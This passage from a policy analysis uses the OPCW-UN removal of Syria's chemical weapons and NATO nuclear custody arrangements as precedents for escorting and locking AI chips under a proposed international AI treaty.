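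The Convention has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. On 27 September the OPCW Executive Council told Syria to eliminate its whole programme by the middle of 2014 and to let inspectors into any site. The UN Security Council endorsed the plan later that day in resolution 2118.

Removing the weapons required a UN resolution as well as Syria's consent. The Convention forbids its members to acquire chemical weapons or transfer them to anyone, so Denmark could have broken it by putting Syrian mustard agent on a ship. The UN Security Council (2013) therefore authorised states to "acquire, control, transport, transfer and destroy" the weapons. It did not authorise anyone to punish Syria for failing to cooperate. Russia had insisted that punishment require a second decision, according to IOL's *Chemical weapons convoys targeted* (2014),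 a Reuters report, and Russia could have vetoed that decision.

The OPCW Executive Council's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (November 2013) let Syria keep ownership of the chemicals until they were destroyed, but ended its possession, jurisdiction and control once they left its territory. Syria would therefore have had trouble demanding the return of a ship already at sea. In exchange, Syrian representatives could watch the transport and the destruction. The Council said its decision set no precedent, but negotiators of a chip treaty could still copy the wording.

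### Who answered for the staff and the cargo?

In the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), Ban Ki-moon proposed a joint mission of the OPCW and the UN, with about 100 staff. The OPCW would inspect and verify. The UN would handle logistics, coordination and security arrangements, but the mission would rely on the Syrian government to keep its staff safe. Ban repeated this last point in later letters. In his letter of 27 November, which UN Report's *UNSG Ban's plan to move chemical weapons out of Syria* (2013) reproduces, he described the safety of the staff as Syria's "ultimate responsibility".

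The founding letter made Syria responsible for destroying the chemicals but did not settle who would guard them on the road, because nobody had yet decided that they would leave the country. The November decision settled this. Ahmet Üzümcü, the agency's head, explained in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (2013) that Syria was responsible for packing the chemicals and transporting them safely until they were aboard the ships. Ban left the countries supplying the ships to agree among themselves who would have custody after that and who would pay for an accident.

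| Stage | Who moved the cargo | Who guarded it | How outsiders checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 storage sites | Syria | Syrian forces | Inspectors, or remote checks when fighting kept them away |
| Road to the port of Latakia | Syria | Syrian forces | Seals and satellite locators |
| Port of Latakia | Syria, until loading | Syrian forces, with an offer of help from Russia | Inspectors |
| Mediterranean | Danish and Norwegian merchant ships | Danish, Norwegian, British, Russian and Chinese warships | Records from loading and unloading |

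The mission had some protection of its own. Its staff drove armoured vehicles, and Romanian bodyguards guarded its head, the Dutch diplomat Sigrid Kaag. A Danish team was due to replace the Romanians in March 2014. The bodyguards had no duty to defend the chemicals.

Kaag also met Syrian opposition leaders in Istanbul, who said they supported safe passage for the convoys. Their support was useful, although they could not speak for every armed group along the road. The two organisations did not sign an agreement with the government on the mission's legal status in Syria until 5 February 2014, four months after the first staff reached Damascus. Before then, they worked under the immunities that resolution 2118 had given them.

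### The road to Latakia

Foreign governments equipped the Syrian guards instead of replacing them. The United States supplied nearly 3,000 drums, along with satellite locators and loading equipment. China sent ten ambulances and some surveillance cameras. Russia flew in 50 ordinary trucks and 25 armoured ones, according to the January issue of the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2014), and also delivered 13 field kitchens from Belarus.

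This kept foreign troops off Syrian roads, but it meant giving military equipment to one side in a civil war. Armoured trucks supplied to carry chemicals to a port could also carry soldiers to the front. In November Ban asked governments that were considering such gifts to deal with Syria directly, and encouraged Syria to look at other ways of securing the roads.

For the first load, on 5 and 6 January 2014, inspectors at the storage sites compared the chemicals with Syria's declaration, listed what went into each shipping container, took random samples and sealed the containers. Syrian forces then drove them to Latakia, on the Mediterranean coast. When the containers arrived on 7 January, inspectors checked the lists and seals and opened some containers at random. Danish customs officers screened the load before it went aboard a Danish ship. The OPCW's monthly reports describe inspectors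 at the storage sites and at the port but mention none travelling with the trucks.

That first load was late. Syria was supposed to send out its most dangerous chemicals, mainly mustard agent and the ingredients of nerve agents, by 31 December 2013 and nearly everything else by 5 February 2014, but it missed both deadlines. In December Üzümcü mentioned bad weather, slow clearances for equipment in transit, and heavy fighting that had closed a main road between Damascus and Homs. Syria said it had information about threats to the convoys and wanted armoured covers for ten of the containers.

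By 22 February only three loads had left, carrying 4.5% of the most dangerous chemicals. The February issue of the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2014) reports that Syria then had all the equipment it had asked for. Syria had proposed a schedule of 31 movements ending in late May. International planners thought the end of March was possible, and Syria brought its end date forward to 13 April, with two more weeks for sites it could not reach.

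The trucks then moved faster until 21 March, when fighting broke out north of Latakia. Syria told the mission that it needed the convoy guards for the battle and stopped the shipments for two weeks, as Ban reported in the United Nations' *Letter dated 25 April 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014). Host guards can be called away whenever the host is at war, because the government will put its own survival ahead of a delivery date. During the pause, Syrian personnel still moved chemicals from exposed sites to safer ones.

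Shipments resumed on 4 April in smaller convoys. By 24 April Syria had made 18 movements, and 96% of the most dangerous chemicals had left. About 7.5% of the whole stockpile remained, all at one site near Damascus that the government said it could not safely empty. The last chemicals sailed on 23 June, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI, almost six months after the first deadline.

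Other countries paid for the delays, because after each load the cargo ships and their escorts went back to international waters to wait for the next one. In January, Üzümcü complained to Syria about the expense for Denmark and Norway, but neither he nor their navies could make the trucks leave sooner.

### The attempted attacks of 27 January

Syrian authorities told the mission that there had been two attempted attacks on chemical convoys on 27 January 2014. The UN included this in its next monthly report to the Security Council but, as IOL noted, gave no location. The published accounts don't identify the attackers or mention any independent witness.

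Syria had made similar claims before. In early January, its OPCW representative reported assaults on two storage sites, according to an anonymous European diplomat cited in OODA Loop's *Syria Reports 2 Attacks on Chemical Arms Sites* (2014). In March, Syria's UN ambassador wrote that "armed terrorist groups" were attacking the sites and the transports (Ja'afari, *Identical letters dated 25 March 2014 from the Permanent Representative*, 2014). His evidence was an online video of a suicide bombing near Damascus, in which the jihadist Nusrah Front used a vehicle carrying seven tonnes of explosive. He did not connect the bombing to any convoy.

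The danger was real. On 6 May, a mortar round landed about 300 metres from the mission's headquarters and injured two Syrians who worked for the UN and the mission, according to the United Nations (2014). But Syria also had a reason to stress the danger, because it was behind schedule and was asking for more equipment and time.

Inspectors were also least able to check the shipment of 27 January, because fighting had kept them away from the storage sites. They verified the loading remotely and made a full inventory at the port. This gave the government an opportunity to hold back some drums and blame rebels, though nothing suggests that it did, and the load reached the ships that day. An observer with the convoy could at least have reported whether anyone had attacked it.

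### Rival warships in separate groups

Two merchant ships, the Danish *Ark Futura* and the Norwegian *Taiko*, carried the cargo at sea, escorted by two naval groups. Danish commodore Torben Mikkelsen led the Danish, Norwegian and British ships, while Russia led a group with China, according to MarineLink's *Ships Remove More Chemical Materials from Syria*. PBS NewsHour reported in *First chemical weapons leave Syria* (2014) that the Syrian navy also helped escort the first load.

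Neither group took orders from the other. The governments met in Moscow on 27 December to agree on how their ships would coordinate in Syrian waters and at the port, according to an OPCW statement (2013). When the third load left on 10 February, the British took part only in international waters, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Third shipment of chemical weapons leaves the Syrian port of Lattakia* (2014). This let Syria accept help from a Western coalition without having every member's warships off its coast.

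Keeping the groups separate probably helped the operation continue after Russia seized Crimea, because quarrelling governments can keep two groups of ships at sea more easily than they can share one command. NATO and Russia had been planning their first joint mission, an escort for the *Cape Ray*, the American ship that would destroy the worst chemicals. NATO suspended that planning on 5 March. On 1 April its foreign ministers suspended all practical cooperation with Russia, but the shipments from Latakia resumed three days later.

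The escorts also had a simpler job than guards on a truck, because they had to keep attackers away from the merchant ships but did not hold the cargo. A Russian captain who distrusted the Danes could watch the *Ark Futura* from his own bridge.

### What the checks could establish

In early July, dockworkers at the Italian port of Gioia Tauro transferred the most dangerous chemicals to the *Cape Ray*. American crews neutralised them in international waters while OPCW inspectors watched. The crews had destroyed all 581 tonnes of a sarin ingredient by mid-August, according to SEJ's *U.S. Completes Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons At Sea* (2014). Other chemicals and the waste from the ship went to plants in Britain, Finland, Germany and Texas.

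The whole declared stockpile had therefore left Syria during the war, except for some isopropanol, an ordinary alcohol used to make sarin. Syria destroyed that isopropanol at home. An OPCW statement in The Trench's *OPCW announces final CW shipment out of Syria* describes this as the first removal of an entire arsenal of this kind during a civil war.

Trapp (2015), in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*, concluded that the records gave adequate assurance that nobody had diverted any of the declared material. He relied on linked records of the first inspections, each movement, loading and unloading, and destruction. The review was not fully independent, because the OPCW commissioned it and commented on the draft, and Trapp interviewed mainly OPCW staff. But the full set of records would have been hard to fake, because the later ones came from other countries.

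Inspectors did fairly little physical testing inside Syria. At the port, they screened a random selection of the chemicals with a portable instrument that identifies a substance by how it scatters light. Laboratories analyzed the cargo only after it had left the country. A drum of the wrong liquid might therefore have gone undetected until then, and finding it would have revealed a fraud without recovering the missing chemical.

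When inspectors could not reach a site, Syrian personnel could film it with a sealed camera that recorded the place and time, and the inspectors authenticated the pictures afterwards. They verified two sites this way in November 2013. Inspectors under a chip treaty could use such cameras for a small depot in a dangerous area, although the person holding the camera would choose what to film.

### Chemicals outside the convoys

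The escorts and seals could not protect anyone from chemicals Syria never declared. Mauroni describes a UN report that found at least two, and possibly five, later attacks in which Syrian military helicopters dropped chlorine. Those attacks broke the Convention, but they are weak evidence of a hidden stockpile, because chlorine has many civilian uses and is easy to buy.

The use of sarin is much stronger evidence. In October 2017, investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for releasing it in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. The sarin must have come from chemicals that Syria had kept back or made afterwards.

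In its monthly reports in early 2014, the OPCW said the Syrian authorities were extending "the necessary cooperation", but a 2025 decision by its Executive Council, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, refers to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government. Both descriptions could be partly true, since Syria may have cooperated over what it had declared in order to draw attention away from the rest.

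The order of work probably made that easier. The OPCW first sent a team to examine gaps in Syria's declaration systematically in April 2014, when most of the declared chemicals were already gone. Trapp notes the argument that this work should have started sooner, but says other work had to take priority under the circumstances. Inspectors had a deadline for moving the known chemicals and few people to search for others.

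The search became easier after Assad fell in December 2024. Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* reports that by January 2026 OPCW teams had visited 19 locations, only four of which Syria had declared. They had collected six samples and more than 6,000 documents. A visit doesn't prove that a site held weapons, and more visits were to come. The 2025 decision provides for destroying any remnants where inspectors find them, which avoids another set of convoys.

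### How much credit does the escort deserve?

Syria most likely agreed to disarm because of the threat of American strikes. It had stayed outside the Convention for years, then agreed within weeks of the threat. Mauroni credits Obama's resolve, and argues that it also kept Syrian forces from using mustard or nerve agents for the rest of his presidency. The threat does less to explain why so little of the stockpile moved in January and so much in April.

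The share of the most dangerous chemicals removed rose from 4.5% on 22 February to 96% on 24 April. The choice of escort doesn't explain the increase, because Syrian forces guarded the road and the same mission inspected the cargo in both months. Something else must have caused it, such as the new equipment, the revised schedule, the course of the fighting, or a change of mind by the Syrian government.

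Russia's influence is harder to measure. Russia supplied trucks and warships and had staked its prestige on the deal, but it also protected Syria. In December and January it blocked Security Council press statements condemning attacks on Aleppo, according to Security Council Report's *February 2014 Monthly Forecast* (2014). Assad therefore had a powerful ally that wanted the chemicals gone but would shield him from punishment if they left late. Russian diplomats may well have pressed him in private, but the public evidence mostly shows Russia helping and protecting him.

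The escort arrangement made it easy for Syria to agree to the removal, because Assad did not have to admit a foreign army and his own forces received trucks. American officials had considered sending troops to secure the chemical sites in 2012, and worst-case press estimates ranged from 50,000 to 75,000 people. The joint mission planned for about 100. The arrangement helped a government that had decided to hand over its declared weapons, but there is no sign that it could have forced an unwilling one to do so.

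The United States and China would be harder to pressure than Syria or Iraq, and neither has a patron that could pressure it. Paraguay or another smaller state would be closer to Syria's position, though without fighting along its roads.

### A cargo that nobody wanted to keep

Few outsiders wanted Syria's chemicals. Some armed groups might have used them as weapons, but a thief would have needed protective equipment and would have found few buyers. AI chips would be more tempting to steal because they are harmless to handle and easy to sell. A cargo as heavy as Syria's would hold roughly 10,000 eight-chip H100 servers, at about 130 kilograms each, with chips worth some $2.5 billion at 2025 prices.

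The same difference applies to the governments involved. Donors paid to have the chemicals destroyed, putting just over €50 million into the OPCW's fund by September 2015. Nobody suspected Denmark of wanting mustard agent for itself, and Russia could accept an American ship as the cargo's last stop because the crew was going to destroy it under inspection. China would be much less willing to accept an American ship carrying Chinese chips, because the chips would still work when they arrived and every country that supplied an escort would have a use for them.

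Chips have some advantages over chemical weapons as cargo. They need no chemical response team or specially equipped ship, and a stalled truck would not endanger the nearest village. They can also go by air, which in Syria might have avoided the road to Latakia. Their serial numbers make them easier to account for than a liquid in a drum.

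## Which escort suits which part of the journey?

No escort protects well against all five dangers. The table rates how much each escort would reduce each danger, compared with sending the truck alone. Ratings marked "J" are judgments. The others are based on real cases, usually only one or two and mostly involving other cargoes.

| Escort | Outside thieves | Insiders | Seizure by the host | Seizure by the escort's own government | Stranding by a dispute |
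|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host forces | Strong: Syria's forces got its declared chemicals to port during a war | Weak (J): guards could help hide a theft | None: at Falluja, the host's own trucks carried the equipment away | None: the host is their government | Fair: they need no foreign permits, but Syria halted its convoys for two weeks |
| Mixed crews | Fair: they are armed, but attacks ended the patrols on Syria's M4 highway | Strong (J): each crew watches the other | Weak: equal numbers gave no balance in Abyei once one side had a brigade nearby | Fair (J): the other crew can resist or raise the alarm | Weak: the two halves of Sudan's joint units fought each other |
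| Neutral state's forces | Fair: they are armed, but the Sinai force gave up outposts under threat | Fair (J): they have no stake in the theft, but a gang could bribe them | Fair (J): a seizure would draw in a third government | Fair (J): it depends on how much that country wants chips | Fair: India finished its task in Korea although both sides complained |
| Agency staff | Weak: rebels in Sierra Leone captured about 500 UN peacekeepers | Fair: linked records in Syria made diversion of declared cargo hard to hide | Weak: inspectors at Falluja photographed the trucks but could not stop them | Strong (J): no single government commands them | Weak (J): the United States or China could block a Council decision |
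| Private contractors | Fair: armed guards deterred pirates, but two Californian escorts lost their trucks | Weak: consultants suspect the drivers in the Californian thefts | Weak: Indian police arrested everyone on the *Seaman Guard Ohio* | Fair (J): a home government can put pressure on a company | Fair (J): another firm can take over, but gun licences stop at the border |

Host police are good at stopping robbers but can't be relied on to prevent misconduct in their own ranks. Agency staff could not fight off a gang, but they keep good records and belong to no single government. Having a few agency inspectors follow a police convoy therefore covers more of the dangers than adding police would. No escort in the table rates better than "fair" against a host that decides to seize the load, so protection against seizure has to come from something other than escorts.

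### Leg by leg

For **a road convoy inside the United States or China**, the national police should guard the trucks, since neither country would accept anyone else. Observers from the rival country should follow with their own seals and a direct line home, to catch any secret swap of the chips ordered by the host government. An inspector from a third country, employed by the Technical Body, would also help, because Beijing could dismiss a lone American's report more easily than two matching reports. The parties should also agree on a short arrival window. If the drive takes eight hours, for example, they should require an explanation for any truck that hasn't arrived after twelve.

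**A road convoy in a smaller treaty country.** Where the police control the road, they should guard the load while American and Chinese observers watch. Where they do not, the best armed alternative is soldiers from a neutral country that both the United States and China have approved, if the host will admit them. Bringing in foreign soldiers will often be too much trouble for a small load. Twenty H100s were worth about $600,000 at 2025 prices, so buying them from the owner and destroying them under observation could be simpler than negotiating a status-of-forces agreement.

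**Transit through a third state.** Guards' legal powers change at each border, so the guards should change there too, but the observers and seals should stay with the load the whole way. The load is most vulnerable at the handover, so officers from both sides should check the seals together and sign for them, and somebody should confirm the new driver's identity. If the chips come from a state that is leaving the treaty, the Technical Body should own them before they reach the first border.

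**A sea or air crossing.** Most shipments should go by air. Installed in eight-chip servers, 1,000 H100s weigh about 16 tonnes and fit on one cargo plane, and 10,000 would need only two or three large ones. A direct flight takes hours and robbers can't stop it on the way, so police at both airports and observers on board should be enough.

The main danger during a flight is that a country the plane flies over will force it to land. In May 2021, Belarus used a false bomb warning to make a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius land in Minsk, where police arrested an opposition journalist. Planners should choose routes over open sea or over states that have promised in writing to let the plane pass.

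Ships make sense when a country refuses overflight or the load is very large. A merchant vessel whose flag state both powers trust could carry the chips and observers, with armed guards only where there are pirates. Separate groups of warships could accompany a big shipment from a withdrawing state, as they did off Syria.

### One load under three arrangements

Suppose 1,000 H100-equivalents leave a Brazilian company for a monitored facility ten hours away by road. Two hours into the drive, thieves take the chips to a building that already has power, cooling and network cables. They need 72 hours to get the chips running, and at least another 12 days to reach the draft treaty's banned threshold. Staff at the monitored facility normally need five days to install and test new servers. All these times except the 12 days are assumptions.

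| Arrangement | Who could take the load | Who would know, and when | Time left before the chips run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian police alone | The government, the police, or robbers with inside help | Other parties after 8 hours if the truck never arrives; after more than 5 days if it arrives with fakes | 64 hours, or none |
| Brazilian police with American and Chinese observers | The government openly, or robbers by force; a quiet swap would have to fool both observer teams | Washington and Beijing within minutes, or after 2 hours if the observers go silent | 70 to 72 hours |
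| Uruguayan soldiers with agency seals | The soldiers or their government, or Brazil by force; robbers would find it harder | The agency within minutes if the soldiers report honestly; otherwise on arrival, or after more than 5 days with fakes and copied seals | About 72 hours, 64 hours, or none |

With *Brazilian police alone*, the other parties depend on Brazil's account of the journey. If the truck goes missing, the government can say it has broken down. Under the draft, a party may take five days to clarify a complaint, and by then the chips would have been running for two days. If convincing fakes arrive on time, nobody complains until the thieves are well into their training run.

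With *observers from both rivals*, Washington and Beijing learn of a theft while the truck is still on the road. If Brazil is honest, its police can close the motorways and search warehouses the truck could have reached. If Brazil took the load itself, the two governments have nearly three days to threaten its future chip imports, demand an inspection of suspicious buildings and search satellite images for the truck. These steps may not recover the chips, but Brazil could not expect to keep the theft secret.

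The *Uruguayan soldiers* would be the hardest for a gang to rob, but they would also have the truck, the guns and no independent witness. An ordinary seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it, so a dishonest escort could gain eight hours by staying quiet. Seals that transmit an alarm when they break would remove much of this risk, and rival observers in a second vehicle would reduce it further. The agency would also have to pass any alarm on to Washington and Beijing at once, since waiting for a Council meeting could use up most of the 72 hours.

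Fakes cause the longest delay in both arrangements without rival observers. The cheapest remedy is to switch on a random sample of servers at the facility's gate on the day they arrive, which could cut that delay from five days to a few hours.

### When an alarm is worth more than a guard

An alarm helps only if someone can act on it in time:

time to raise the alarm + time to respond < time until the chips are running.

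If the Brazilian police need 24 hours to find the building, an alarm within 48 hours is soon enough in this example. The alarm has to come much sooner if the thieves plan to resell the chips, because they may need only two hours to unload the truck into several vans. After that, the police have to look for many small loads.

A faster alarm is a better purchase than a stronger guard if the share of stolen loads it would help recover before anyone used them is larger than the share of thefts the guard would prevent. Against a national army, a guard would prevent almost no thefts, so the alarm is better even if diplomatic pressure has only a modest chance of getting the chips back. On a road that militias control, an alarm would help recover almost none of the stolen loads because no police will come, so the parties should spend the money on soldiers or keep the chips off the road.

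The alarm also has to be believable. A government that wanted an excuse to bomb a rival's data centre could invent a theft, since the draft permits Protective Actions on credible evidence. If trackers fail on one trip in twenty, officials will start to ignore their alarms. Matching reports from American and Chinese observers would reduce both problems.

### Guards who do not hold the keys

The United States has stationed nuclear weapons with European allies since 1954 and has let those allies do much of the guarding. The host country was originally responsible for security, according to a 2023 "Nuclear Notebook" column by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. At least one American custodian stayed with the weapons at all times, including during transport and after crews had loaded them onto aircraft.

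This arrangement is close to a police convoy with a foreign observer, and at first it worked badly. In 1960, investigators from a congressional committee found that the controls often existed more in theory than in practice. Some allies could have launched the weapons on their own, particularly those on aircraft waiting on alert. President Kennedy temporarily halted further deployments, and engineers developed coded locks for the weapons, called Permissive Action Links.

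The locks' security depended on how well people managed the codes. According to the nuclear security expert Bruce Blair, whom Kristensen and colleagues cite, anyone could easily have bypassed the locks until 1977 because the code was eight zeros, which was an open secret. Modern versions use six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

The division of work has lasted. About 100 American bombs remained in five European countries in 2023. According to Chatham House, the US Air Force has custody of the weapons and maintains their bunkers, while the host maintains the fences and motion detectors and controls access to the site. The United States keeps the arming codes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. At bases that belong to the host's air force, an American squadron of roughly 125 to 150 people handles custody, according to GlobalSecurity's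 *Munitions Support Squadron*.

The hosts' guarding has been uneven. An internal Air Force review, reported in Kristensen's *“Most” Nuclear Weapon Sites In Europe Do Not Meet US Security Requirements* (2008), found that most sites needed significant extra resources. Some guards were conscripts with as little as nine months' service. American inspectors could not make surprise visits, because the hosts and NATO required notice. But the Air Force had ordered the review after its own failure in August 2007, when it lost track of six warheads for 36 hours, during which they were flown across the United States.

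Incirlik, in southern Turkey, is the hardest case. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkish authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander and cut off outside power to the base for several days. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the base lacks adequate security, but that the bombs are in secure vaults with built-in precautions. A host that turned hostile could probably overrun the base, but it would still need the codes to arm the bombs.

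Guards are easier to choose if they don't also hold the keys. If the police cannot open the load without others noticing, the parties can pick them for their strength and local knowledge and worry less about their loyalty. The keys can go to people the police cannot influence. For a load in Brazil, the American and Chinese observers would each hold the key to a separate lock. For a load in China, the Americans or the Technical Body would need to hold the key to at least one lock.

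The comparison makes chip shipments look easier to secure than they are, because the hosts in Europe are American allies and the bombs usually stay in one place. More importantly, a Permissive Action Link is part of the weapon, but a padlock is only part of the container, so anyone who steals the truck can cut it off and use the chips. The keys would matter as much as they do at Incirlik only if the lock were in the chip.

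### Splitting the load

Without such a lock, the parties can still make each theft less useful, most simply by sending ten loads of 100 chips instead of one of 1,000. A thief who took one load would need about 117 days to reach the banned threshold instead of 12. Ten trips also give thieves ten chances, so the average number of chips lost might not change, but each loss would be smaller. A government that wanted all 1,000 would have to keep stealing after the first theft had alerted everyone.

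Shipping essential parts separately is less promising. An H100's processor and memory are in one package, and separating them would ruin it. Workers can remove the chips from their servers, though, and the most powerful version of the H100 plugs into a special board that holds four or eight chips. The boards and network equipment could therefore travel by another road a week later. That would hinder a gang, but a government could use boards from servers it already owns. Taking apart 125 servers also risks breaking expensive hardware. Separation costs least for new chips, because they leave the packaging plant before anyone has built them into servers.

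### Chips that need permission to run

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor that controls what goes in and out. Governments could require this "guarantee processor" to hold a valid licence before the chip does any work. The licence would expire after a set time and could need signatures from all of a group of governments or from a majority. If someone forced the enclosure open, it would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

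Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever has the chip controls which signals reach it and can block an order to shut down. Expiry matters because a thief cannot block it in the same way.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that suits transport particularly well. It would scatter thousands of small security circuits through the chip, each controlling an essential operation.

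1. When the chip powers on, every circuit has an allowance of zero, so the chip cannot compute.
2. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authorising body.
3. The authorising body signs that number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls with each operation until it needs a new licence.

A chip in a crate is switched off, so it would arrive at a thief's data centre with no allowance. Old licences would not work, because the random numbers would be new. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of a chip like the H100, and a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the computing circuits around them.

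The lock is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A government that physically holds the chips is a harder opponent, and Petrie treats stopping one as the more ambitious case. Breaking into 1,000 chips one by one would also be easier than breaking into 10,000. The lock would therefore be strongest against gangs, which the police can already handle fairly well, and less certain against a state.

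Somebody also has to hold the signing keys. If the United States and China must both sign each licence, either could idle the other's data centres by refusing. If signatures from any two of the United States, China and the Technical Body are enough, neither country can block a licence alone, but the Body could side with one against the other. Using the lock only for transport would lower the stakes. The chips would need joint approval once, after inspectors had counted them at the destination, and would then get a licence lasting for years. A government could accept that more easily than a permanent foreign veto over its computers, but it would do nothing about chips stolen after being unlocked.

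China would also worry about a hidden back door in a lock that Americans had designed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could build its own security processor. Both processors would go in the same device, which would shut down if their outputs differed. Either side could halt the device as easily as it could halt the two-crew convoy.

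They also suggest that chips keep a log of when they were switched on. This might be as valuable to escorts as the lock, because the log would show if a government had used the chips on the way and then delivered them intact.

### What existed in late 2026

Almost none of this was available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a rating of "low technological readiness" for on-chip mechanisms because they lack working prototypes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges the relevant security features in current and next-generation chips unlikely to be robust.

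Checking a chip's location is closer to practical use. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a basic version for the H100 and that Nvidia is working on one for its newer Blackwell chips. They estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that many older chips cannot get the feature because they lack the necessary firmware. Location checks also don't help while chips are in transit.

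Congress was also considering location checks. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to verify where their AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him it could do this. The industry's trade association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March. The bill was one of three on chip security that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

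Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it will not produce authorisation locks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes wording that gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and lets periodic inspections satisfy it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and forbids features that disable a chip without due process.

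For chips already in use, the fastest option is a firmware update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that manufacturers might be able to make existing chips require periodic authorisation this way. Inspectors could install the update before loading the truck. They would need the manufacturer's help, because the chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A skilled attacker could sometimes defeat the update by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the signature. Most robbers could not do that, but a government laboratory probably could.

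Locks built into the hardware would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with such locks would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began serious work on them, or between 2030 and 2034 if work began at the end of 2026. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take one to two years if inspectors are already tracking the chips. Even that is far longer than the 120 days their draft allows for consolidation. The first convoys would therefore carry chips that work for whoever has them, with a firmware lock at best.
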